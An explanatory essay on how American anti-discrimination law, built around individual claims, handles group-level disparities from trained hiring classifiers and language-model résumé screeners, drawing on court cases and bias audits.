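# Why anti-discrimination law protects individuals but struggles with group-level harm from learned decision systems

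## What discrimination law forbids and how a trained classifier sorts people

Discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and certain others from treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Most of the main American statutes date from the 1960s and 1970s, when a manager or loan officer made the decision and the typical complaint came from someone they had rejected. Many such decisions now begin with a classifier, a model trained on past data that scores people or sorts them into categories. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

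A hypothetical company receives 2,000 applications for a job, 1,000 each from groups A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic. Its classifier passes 300 applicants from A and 200 from B on to a recruiter. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass, is 30% for A and 20% for B. Dividing B's rate by A's gives an impact ratio of about 0.67, and American regulators treat a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign.

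Group B does worse. At group A's selection rate, 100 more members of B would have reached the recruiter, but nobody can say which of the 800 rejected members would have advanced. No manager disliked them, and the company never told the model who belonged to which group, so it is unclear who was wronged and what caused it. Group-level harm is disadvantage of this kind, which shows up in a group's outcomes but cannot be traced to identified members. It fits awkwardly into discrimination law, which mostly works through claims by individuals.

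### The statutes

The United States prohibits discrimination through separate statutes for different sectors. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment and lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental, advertising and financing of homes, and its list also includes disability and familial status. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to lenders and covers marital status, age and the receipt of public assistance. Title VII does not cover age, so the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged forty and over. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains this sector-by-sector approach historically, noting that jobs, homes, schools and credit shape the course of a life and that people had deliberately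 used exclusion from them to keep some groups down.

Title VII and the Fair Housing Act are worded in terms of individuals. The core of Title VII, the U.S. Code section *Unlawful employment practices*, bars an employer from refusing to hire "any individual" because of "such individual's race" or another listed characteristic. The Fair Housing Act likewise refers to denying a dwelling to "any person".

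Claims under these statutes come in two main forms. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face.

The legal standing of disparate impact is currently in dispute. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as they could. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions. In one, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability. In the other, it found that the guidance used to implement Title VII's disparate impact provisions by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, is unconstitutional.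 The provisions themselves, which Congress added to Title VII in 1991, remain in the statute.

### How developers build a classifier

Whether either form of claim fits the screening example depends a good deal on how the classifier reached its decisions, so it helps to know how developers make one.

They begin by choosing a target variable, the thing the model should predict. It has to be measurable. "Good employee" is not, while "still here after a year" is. They then collect training data: records of past people, each with a label (the recorded value of the target for that person) and a set of inputs (whatever else the record holds, such as education or test results). A training procedure adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. What comes out is a score. In the notation of *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, the ideal score for a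 person with inputs x is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with those inputs who turn out to have the outcome Y. The chapter compares it to a lookup table: find the row that matches the applicant, and read off how often such people succeeded. Finally the developers set a threshold. Anyone who scores above it passes. If wrongly passing someone costs as much as wrongly rejecting someone, the best threshold is one half, and if bad hires cost more than missed ones, it should be higher.

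A classifier's score describes a group of similar people. A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten people with the same inputs as an applicant succeeded, and the employer cannot tell from it whether that applicant would be one of the three. This matters for the law because it is part of why it is so hard to say which rejected applicant should have passed.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained four million applications, submitted between 2018 and 2022, that the hiring vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played twelve or sixteen online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk, and pymetrics used their gameplay data as input to its models. It trained a separate model for each client, with at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The model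 gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications fell short. A position drew about 2,400 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at the ones that failed.

The training labels separate people who already hold the job from people picked at random, so a high score means that an applicant plays the games the way current staff do. Playing that way may or may not go with doing the job well, which the study did not try to measure. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

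### Where each step can disadvantage a group

Solon Barocas, who studies machine learning, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014) that nearly every step in building a model can unintentionally hurt a protected group. Legal scholars still work from their list of causes. The law review article, whose final version came out in 2016, also argued that Title VII would excuse many such models because they are predictive. Its hiring examples also appear in evidence given to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, published as *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015).

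Problems can start with the choice of target, the outcome the classifier is trained to predict. An employer who wants the "best" applicants has to choose a measure such as sales, supervisors' ratings or length of stay, and reasonable people will disagree about which to use. Each measure ranks the applicants differently and so may pass different shares of groups A and B. A poor choice does damage even when the data are perfect. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* describes a widely used American health-care algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower risk scores.

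Labels reflect the judgement of whoever recorded them. If an employer has consistently turned away graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will mark such graduates down too. If supervisors rated disabled workers below colleagues who performed no better, the model will learn those ratings, because training treats every label as correct. The screening example could have arisen this way. Suppose 30% of past employees in each group did the job well, but supervisors recorded a third of B's good performers as mediocre. The recorded success rates would then be 30% for A and 20% for B, and a model that reproduced them would pass 300 people from A and 200 from B.

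Even when the labels are accurate, a classifier can make more mistakes about a group if it has little data on that group. Suppose an employer's past employees include 950 members of A and only 50 of B, so it has few examples of B doing well. A rule that is right about 90% of A's members and half of B's is right 88% of the time overall, though for B it is no better than a coin toss. A developer who checks only the overall figure will miss this. The shortage does no harm if the same qualities predict success in both groups. Barocas and Selbst worried about cases where the qualities differ, such as when a few excellent older employees have credentials and backgrounds unlike those of the many excellent younger ones. A model trained mostly on the younger employees will give little weight to what the older ones have in common.

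Coarse inputs can also make a model less accurate for one group. Employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, which reveals little about skill. Suppose 300 applicants in each group could do the job, and 200 of A's but only 100 of B's went to a university that the model favours. Screening on university would miss 100 capable people in A and 200 in B. With more detailed information, the employer would find them, and Barocas and Selbst acknowledge that some companies have used new sources of data to discover skilled people whose credentials don't show their ability, with more diverse workforces as a result. But that information costs money, while the name of a university is free, so an employer can know that its model is less accurate for B and still find that fixing it is not worth the expense.

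A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic the model is not given. Some proxies also predict the target. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. American neighbourhoods are segregated by race, so this distance can also be a proxy for race. Evolv dropped it, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst admitted that they had no rule for such cases, because nobody has an obvious way to decide how strong a link with race is too strong, or how useful an input must be to justify keeping it despite that link. An employer could also choose proxies deliberately to conceal intentional discrimination. Barocas and Selbst considered this the lesser worry, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that few employers would need to conceal it this way.

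The law has the most difficulty when nothing is wrong with the data but the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. If 30% of A's 1,000 applicants and 20% of B's 1,000 would do the job well, a model that predicted perfectly would pass 300 from A and 200 from B. Such differences have causes outside the model. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model finds that people who shop at certain stores, bank at certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. Those facts predict default partly because segregation, unequal inheritance and unequal access to ordinary credit have shaped where people live and shop, so the model produces a racial disparity even when it works exactly as intended.

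Biased labels and a real difference in base rates can thus produce identical results, 300 and 200. Nobody can tell the two causes apart from the selection rates or the employer's own records, because the base rate in those records is only the rate at which supervisors wrote down "good". Distinguishing them requires an independent measure of who does the job well, and no such measure exists for most jobs.

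### Why deleting race does not remove it

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that removing the protected characteristic from a classifier's inputs is generally not a sufficient remedy, because other variables encode the same information. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness.

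Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 80% of B and 20% of A live in one part of the city. That makes 800 members of B and 200 members of A, so an applicant who lives there has an 80% chance of belonging to B. Suppose also that 80% of B and 20% of A attended one of a certain set of schools, and that the two clues are independent within each group, so members who live in the area are no more likely than other members of their group to have attended those schools. Then 640 members of B (80% of 800) and 40 members of A (20% of 200) have both clues. An applicant with both therefore has a 94% chance of belonging to B (640 of 680).

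Odds give the same result. The odds that an applicant belongs to B start at 1 to 1. Each clue is four times as common in B as in A, so it multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 4 to 1 (80%) after the first clue and 16 to 1 (94%) after the second. A third such clue would make them 64 to 1 (about 98%).

We now train a model on the biased labels from the earlier example, which record success for 30% of A and 20% of B. Its only inputs are these two clues, and we assume that neither has any bearing on the job once group membership is known.

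| Clues present | Members of A | Members of B | Chance of belonging to B | Score from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 640 | 94% | 21% |
| One | 320 | 320 | 50% | 25% |
| Neither | 640 | 40 | 6% | 29% |

With race among the inputs, the model would have scored every member of A at 30% and every member of B at 20%. Without it, the scores still range from 21% to 29%. If the employer sets the threshold at 22%, the model rejects 640 members of B and 40 members of A. Removing race allows 360 members of B to pass and causes 40 members of A to fail because they live and study where most of B does, but most of the disadvantage to B remains.

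The clues can be much weaker than these. *Classification* mentions visits to Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other share a habit, that habit alone barely helps tell the groups apart. But with a hundred independent habits of that strength, guessing the group that most of them point to is right about 84% of the time, and an ordinary browsing history contains far more than a hundred.

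That result depends on the facts being independent, though. If everybody in that part of the city goes to the local schools, and nobody else does, knowing the school adds nothing to knowing the address, and the chance stays at 80%. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) checked how far real data resemble the textbook case. They used the electronic health records of some five million American patients who had reported their own race, and tried to predict race first from names and addresses, then by adding more than 1,000 facts about insurance, allergies, diagnoses and procedures. The added facts improved the predictions little, and race remained hard to predict for many patients.

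This result is a useful correction to the idea that enough data will always reveal race, but it comes from one setting, and Cheng and colleagues cite other research in which models recognised patients' race from X-ray images with high accuracy. It also offers limited reassurance, because names and addresses had already supplied most of the available information, and employers and lenders usually hold both. A model also doesn't have to identify anyone's race with confidence to carry over a disparity. Using only the address, the model in the example above would score residents of the area at 22% and everyone else at 28%. Since most of B lives there and most of A does not, the average score would be about 23% for B and 27% for A, which preserves more than a third of the ten-point gap between the groups.

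### Three kinds of group-level harm

The pymetrics records show large-scale harm to a protected group. The inputs came from games and included no names or addresses, and the vendor says it works to remove group disparities from each model before a client uses it. But Bommasani and colleagues looked at positions with enough applicants who had stated their race, and found that in about 11% of them, Black applicants passed at less than four fifths of the rate of the most-selected group, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was about 5%. If each group had been recommended at the top rate for those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone through. These figures probably understate the harm, because some 60% of applicants did not give their race. They are also only counts, so, as with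 the 100 missing members of group B, nobody can identify the individual candidates behind the 11,513 applications.

Harm can also fall on a group that isn't listed in any statute. Swisher lists the features hiring models use to sort people: commute distance, word choice, employment gaps and behavioural test results. A model that marks down everyone with a two-year gap on their résumé disadvantages a recognisable group, but its members have no claim under American discrimination law unless the gap correlates with sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

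Some people have nothing in common except being rejected. Most of the pymetrics applicants applied only once, but of those who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. A few would do so by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated, in effect, how often ten different applicants, one for each position, would all fail. The actual rate of total rejection was higher than the rate expected by chance for every number of applications they examined. The vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and models that weigh the same results in similar ways will tend to reject the same people. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model.

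A simulation suggests that these applicants were not simply unsuited to the work. The researchers had the vendor run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. The difficulty was in finding the positions whose models would do so. An applicant would have to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

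The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, most of which presumably did not share a vendor. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted callbacks from employers, but it points to the shared vendor as the source of the excess. An applicant rejected ten times cannot find out whether ten employers deciding independently would also have rejected them.

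## Disparate treatment: proving that one person was treated worse

Title VII protects "any individual" from discrimination based on "such individual's" characteristics, so a disparate treatment claim belongs to a person. A rejected applicant from group B has to prove that the company rejected her because she belongs to B. Proof that members of B generally fare badly at the company is not enough by itself.

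In *Disparate Impact and the Unity of Equality Law*, Zatz (2017) calls this injury "status causation", meaning that someone suffers harm at work that she would have escaped if her race, sex or other protected status had been different. For disparate treatment, courts generally also require intent, meaning that the employer took her status into account. When a manager makes the decision, evidence of either status causation or intent is usually evidence of the other, but with a classifier one can be present without the other.

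### The McDonnell Douglas steps

Few managers write down that they rejected someone because of her race. In McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973), the Supreme Court set out a way to prove intent from circumstantial evidence. Percy Green was a Black mechanic whom McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, had laid off. He protested against the company's hiring practices, partly by helping to block the roads to its plant, and the company cited the blockade as its reason for not rehiring him.

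Under the framework, the claimant must make an initial showing, called a prima facie case, before the employer has to answer. In a hiring case, she typically shows that she has the protected characteristic, that she applied for a job she was qualified for, that the employer rejected her, and that it kept considering people with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her. Finally, the claimant must show that this reason is a pretext and that the real reason was discrimination.

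Suppose a manager rejects a qualified woman from group B and keeps interviewing. This gives her a prima facie case. The manager says she lacked experience. During the lawsuit she obtains the company's records and finds that the manager hired a less experienced person from group A, or wrote an email that suggests bias. A jury may infer that her group was the reason. If she finds nothing like that, her claim will probably fail at the pretext step.

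Now suppose the classifier rejects her. She can probably still make her prima facie case if she meets the advertised requirements. The company answers truthfully that she scored below the threshold, and it rejected everyone who did. In the earlier example of a model trained on two clues, where people lived and which schools they attended, 680 applicants had both clues and failed, and 40 of them were members of A. Those 40 are strong evidence for the company because they match the claimant on everything the model used and differ from her only in group. Her claim also fails at the pretext step, this time because there was no concealed reason for her to find.

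The selection rates are not enough to prove her claim. If B had been selected at A's rate, 100 of its 800 rejected members would have passed. With nothing to distinguish her from the other 799, the chance that she is one of those 100 is one in eight, and a civil claimant normally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true.

Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have invited challenges to the McDonnell Douglas framework, but the Court declined to hear one, Licinio v. New York, in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking summary judgment in employment discrimination litigation* (2026). Abolishing the framework would do little for the applicant from B, who would still have to show that her group membership made a difference to the decision.

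### Manhart and the true average

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978) dealt with predictions from group averages. The Department ran a pension plan for about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. A man and a woman of the same age, seniority and salary received the same monthly pension. But women live longer on average, so the average woman's pension cost more, and the Department made women contribute 14.84% more from their pay.

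Nobody disputed that women live longer than men on average. The Department argued that women got their money back through longer retirements, that men would otherwise subsidise them, and that it had based the charge on longevity rather than sex. Justice Stevens's opinion for the Court, which FindLaw reproduces, rejected these arguments. Many women die earlier than the average man. These women took home less pay throughout their careers and got no extra benefits in return, and nobody could identify them in advance. Because the statute protects individuals, "even a true generalization about the class" did not justify charging them more.

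Stevens pointed out that group insurance is full of subsidies: healthy workers pay towards the medical care of sick ones, and single workers towards the pensions of married ones. Longevity depends on many things, but the record showed that the Department had considered only sex. The test was whether the employer would have treated the person differently "but for that person's sex", and here it plainly would have. The Department could not justify charging women more by pointing to the higher cost of their pensions, because Title VII contains no cost defence. But the Court refused to order refunds of past contributions, partly because pension managers could reasonably have believed that the practice was lawful.

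Like every classifier, the Department placed a person in a class and treated her according to the average for that class. The Court objected to the use of sex to define the class. A broader reading of Manhart would outlaw all statistical prediction in hiring. An employer may not give a hiring model sex as an input merely because this makes the model more accurate, but Manhart does not stop the employer from using inputs that correlate with sex.

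In the pension case, Stevens noted that part of the difference in life expectancy might come from men's heavier smoking. Suppose that 40% of men and 20% of women smoke, and that an employer charges smokers $100 a month and everyone else $115 because non-smokers will draw their pensions for longer. Women then pay $112 on average and men $109, but no woman pays more than a man with the same smoking habits, so the employer has not treated any woman differently because of sex.

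The focus on the individual also protects members of majority groups, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) confirmed in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had worked for the agency since 2004. It passed her over for a management job in favor of a lesbian woman, then demoted her and gave her old position to a gay man. The lower courts ruled against her because she had not shown "background circumstances", an extra requirement that the Sixth Circuit imposed only on majority-group claimants. All nine justices rejected that requirement. Justice Jackson's opinion, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Protects Majority Groups From Discrimination*, relied on the same word, "individual". This reasoning also matters for employers who try to correct a disparity, as in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009).

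### Why a close correlate of race is not race

Banks and colleagues expect that when a model reconstructs race from other data, courts will not call it a racial classification. They rely on Hernandez v. New York (1991), in which a prosecutor struck Spanish-speaking Latinos from a jury because, he said, he doubted they would accept the official translation of Spanish testimony. The Supreme Court let the strikes stand. Four justices accepted that the prosecutor's criterion might remove a disproportionate number of Latinos, but considered it race-neutral because he had not adopted it for that purpose. Justice O'Connor went further, writing that a strike raises an equal protection problem only if it is based on race, "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" the reason for it is.

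Hernandez is a constitutional case, but the Court took a similar approach to an employment statute in Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993). A company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension rights were due to vest. The Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though older workers tend to have more of them, so a decision based on years of service is not necessarily based on age. The Court left open whether an employer discriminates by age if it targets workers with long service because it assumes they are old.

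That exception covers a manager who rejects applicants from certain postcodes to keep out Black applicants. It is much harder to apply to a model whose training gave weight to the postcode because this improved its predictions. The postcode may carry the same information about race in both cases, but only the manager chose it because of that information. Banks and colleagues therefore consider the intent standard close to unworkable for complex models.

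### Pattern-or-practice claims

Statistics can sometimes prove intent. In Teamsters v. United States (1977), the federal government sued a trucking company over its long-distance driving jobs, which paid better than its other driving jobs. Of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames, although it employed hundreds of Black and Spanish-surnamed people in other jobs. Witnesses described more than forty specific instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove that discrimination was the company's standard operating procedure. Once the government had done so, courts would presume that each Black or Spanish-surnamed person who had applied for one of these jobs was a victim, unless the company proved otherwise.

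This presumption would greatly help the members of B. The company would have to justify rejecting each applicant, so nobody would have to identify the 100 who should have advanced. But the members of B get the presumption only after proving intentional discrimination, and the usual statistical proof does not work against a classifier.

Zatz explains how that proof works. An expert compares the groups after controlling for characteristics that the law does not protect, such as education. If a gap remains that is too large to attribute to chance, a court may infer that the employer considered race. When a model does not receive group membership, however, everyone with the same inputs x gets the same result:

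P(pass | x, A) = P(pass | x, B).

Controlling for the inputs makes the gap disappear. In the two-clue example, with a threshold of 22%, 96% of group A and 36% of group B pass. But in both groups, every applicant with both clues fails and everyone else passes.

The claimants' expert could object that address and schooling have no bearing on the job in that example and should not be used as controls. This is a good objection, and the full gap returns without those controls. But the objection would show that the employer used poor criteria, while the model would show that race was not one of them. Griggs v. Duke Power (1971) allowed a different kind of claim for such cases, based on the effects of the criteria.

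### Where the model does respond to the person's group

Disparate treatment law still works well when someone writes a rule based on a protected characteristic into the software. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors, alleging that its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The Commission said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified Americans this way. One applicant discovered the cut-off by submitting the same application with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. An age cut-off can be programmed without training data, though commentators often call this an AI case.

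Large language models present a harder case, and employers can use them to score résumés without training a model of their own. A résumé rarely states the applicant's race, but it usually includes a name, which can suggest it. For decades, researchers have sent employers matched applications with different names to see who gets a callback. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that such tests are much easier with an algorithm, since anyone with access can run it again with altered inputs. A manager, by contrast, can't reconsider the same applicant without remembering the first decision.

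In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned work experience, education and skills at random and chose names that signalled race and sex, so any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the names. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. Their VoxDev article *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above white men on a 100-point scale, white women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below.

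These differences matter only to applicants near a cut-off. At a threshold of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, being a Black man lowered the chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points, and being a Black woman raised it by 1.7. If white men pass at 35%, the impact ratio between Black men and Black women is about 0.92, well above the four-fifths (0.8) warning line. A regulator comparing selection rates would see nothing unusual, even though some Black men had lost an interview because of their names alone.

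*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles, each matched to a real job posting. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a net gap of 2.12 points. Human employers in the experiment with 83,000 invented applications had shown a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

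An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a score out of 100, and it scored women higher. Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no, and it called back men more often, by 1.92 points. The résumés and instructions also differed. A claimant would therefore need to test the employer's own model with the employer's own instructions, because a published result for the same model might show the opposite bias.

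More recent models may respond to names very little. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them with 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black-named and white-named applicants was 0.2 points, on a base rate of 56%, and was not distinguishable from zero. A candidate's position in a list affected their ranking about as much as any demographic difference did. The study used only 12 profiles in each field, so it is better evidence about averages than about how a particular applicant is treated.

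Averages can also hide individual cases. Even in the later models that Gao and colleagues tested, including those with no significant racial gap, changing the name reversed the decision in at least 547 pairs.

### Whether a response to a name is treatment "because of" race

An applicant could in principle run her own résumé through the employer's model under a different name. If the result changes, she has direct evidence of what would have happened to her personally. No member of B has such evidence in the screening example. This comparison looks much like the "but for" test in Manhart.

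One changed answer isn't enough, though. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that names also carry associations with social class, which their test could not separate from race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. A model could also react to something peculiar to one name. The applicant would have to repeat the test with many names and show that the answers varied consistently with race.

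An employer might reply, citing Hernandez, that a name is only a correlate of race. This argument seems weaker for names than for postcodes. The prosecutor in Hernandez gave a reason for caring about language that had nothing to do with ethnicity, but it is hard to think of a similar reason for caring whether an applicant is called Emily or Lakisha. Names also carry a lot of information about race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that language models could infer voters' self-reported race from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues) used real teaching applications and found that older models' accuracy in identifying the race and sex a name was meant to signal was usually above 90%.

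Intent is the more serious obstacle. The employer may not have wanted the model to respond to names, or known that it did. On Zatz's theory, the applicant should still count as having suffered discrimination's distinctive injury, since she lost the job because of her race. But the Court in Ames described the disparate treatment provision as a ban on intentional discrimination. Manhart helps the claimant only partly. The Department bore women no ill will and the Court did not require any, but the Department had knowingly based what it charged them on their sex. An employer that tests its model, finds a consistent racial effect and keeps using it is much closer to the Department than one that has never checked, so testing could make an employer easier to sue.

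The origin of these effects further complicates the question of intent. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) stated candidates' characteristics outright instead of signalling them through names. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions and human norms selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Before that training, the same models showed much smaller effects. Developers chose the training, but probably not to influence hiring, and the employer had no part in it. After Ames, a white man rejected because of such a preference would face the same standard of proof as anyone else.

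Employers can avoid claims based on names simply by deleting the names before the model reads the résumé, but this may leave much of the disparity in place. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in their self-descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. A follow-up tested four of the models on 300 résumés, with each model instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. Names, titles and pronouns alone had a detectable effect in four of the eight combinations of model and role, while the wording of the self-descriptions had one in all eight.

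*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that group differences persisted across 18 models even with anonymised résumés, because subtle cultural markers remained in the text. An applicant whom a model marks down for writing "empathetic" can show that she was denied an interview because of that word. To win a disparate treatment claim, she would still have to show that the employer used the word to screen out women.

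## Disparate impact: a group statistic used as proof of harm to individuals

In a disparate impact claim, that applicant would have to show that the employer's practice excludes women at a higher rate than men, but she would not have to prove the employer's purpose. The employer would then have to justify the practice.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The U.S. Supreme Court established this form of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company openly kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four all-white departments. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day the statute took effect, it also introduced two aptitude tests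 for new recruits to the better-paid departments. Existing employees without a diploma could soon transfer by passing tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension, but the pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

The requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no racial purpose behind them. The company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But Zatz notes that 34% of white men in North Carolina had a high school diploma at the time, compared with 12% of Black men.

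Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, traced that gap to the inferior education that Black North Carolinians had received in segregated schools. He held that an employer's good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance. A vice president testified only that they would generally improve the workforce, yet white employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule had continued to do good work and win promotions. The company therefore could not show that its requirements were a business necessity, as the law required.

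Evidence that defeats a statistical claim of disparate treatment can prove disparate impact. Zatz shows this with an example adapted from a federal appeals case, in which 850 white and 150 Black employees apply for 100 promotions. The company promotes 90 white employees (10.6%) and 10 Black employees (6.7%), which looks like bias. The company answers that it promotes only people with diplomas and treats them alike. Diplomas are held by 450 white and 50 Black applicants, and 20% of each group won promotion. This defeats the disparate treatment claim, but it also shows that the diploma rule screened out 67% of Black applicants and 47% of white ones. Similarly, an employer that defends a classifier by showing that equal inputs get equal scores has shown that the disparity comes from the inputs, and now has to justify using them.

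### Wards Cove and the three-step test

In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate impact claims much harder to win. Non-white workers held most of the unskilled jobs at several Alaskan salmon canneries, and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs. Five justices held that this contrast did not establish a prima facie case, because the racial makeup of the workers in the better-paid jobs should have been compared with that of the people qualified for those jobs. They required claimants to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. They also held that an employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and that claimants then had to persuade the court that it was inadequate.

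Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of proving business necessity back on employers but still required plaintiffs to identify a specific practice. The resulting test, now part of Title VII, has three steps.

A claimant from group B must first prove that the company uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". In the screening example, she would point to the classifier and its selection rates of 30% and 20%. If she shows that the elements of the company's decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, she may challenge the whole process. The company must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, she still wins if she identifies a less discriminatory alternative that the company refuses to adopt. Wards Cove had accepted only alternatives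 as cheap and effective as the employer's own practice. Congress told courts to apply the law as it stood before that decision, but as Zatz observes, nobody has settled exactly how different that law was.

At no step does the claimant have to prove that she would have passed if she had belonged to group A.

### What a disparity shows about individuals

None of the workers in Griggs had to prove that he lacked a diploma because he was Black, and such proof would have been nearly impossible to find. Not requiring it is odd in a statute about individuals. The usual explanation is that disparate impact law protects groups, and that the word "individual" matters mainly for disparate treatment.

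Zatz rejects this explanation. He argues that both kinds of claim address the same injury, status causation, and that disparate impact uses a different method to detect it. He likens the method to epidemiologists comparing cancer rates between people exposed to a toxin and people who were not. If the exposed group has more cases than chance would explain, and nothing else accounts for the difference, the exposure caused some of those cancers. Nobody can tell which ones, since many people get cancer without exposure. Regulators act anyway, for the sake of the people whose cancer the exposure caused.

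Zatz borrows an example from Judge Easterbrook. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 people exposed to high doses of X-rays develop cancer, compared with 19,500 of 100,000 people who were not exposed. If the X-rays explain the difference, they caused 500 cancers, or 2.5% of the cases in the exposed group. A doctor could tell any one of those 20,000 patients that the X-rays probably did not cause the cancer, and would be right 97.5% of the time.

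The same reasoning applies to the diploma figures in Griggs. In North Carolina, 12 of every 100 Black men had a diploma, compared with 34 of every 100 white men. At the white rate, 22 more Black men in every 100 would have had one. So of the 88 without a diploma, 22 lacked one because of their race, and the other 66 would have lacked one anyway. The company's rule excluded all 88. On average, each had a 25% chance (22 of 88) of being one of the 22.

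The general formula is

share of rejections that are excess = (r* − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the group's actual pass rate and r* is the rate at which its members would have passed if their status had made no difference. For Griggs, this is (0.34 − 0.12) / 0.88, or 0.25. The excess is a net figure. If a requirement helps some members of a group because of their status and harms others, the two effects partly cancel, and more people have lost out than the formula suggests.

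Zatz finds support in a clause of Title VII that forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive any individual" of opportunities because of that individual's race. A practice can tend to do this even if it excludes some people for reasons other than their race.

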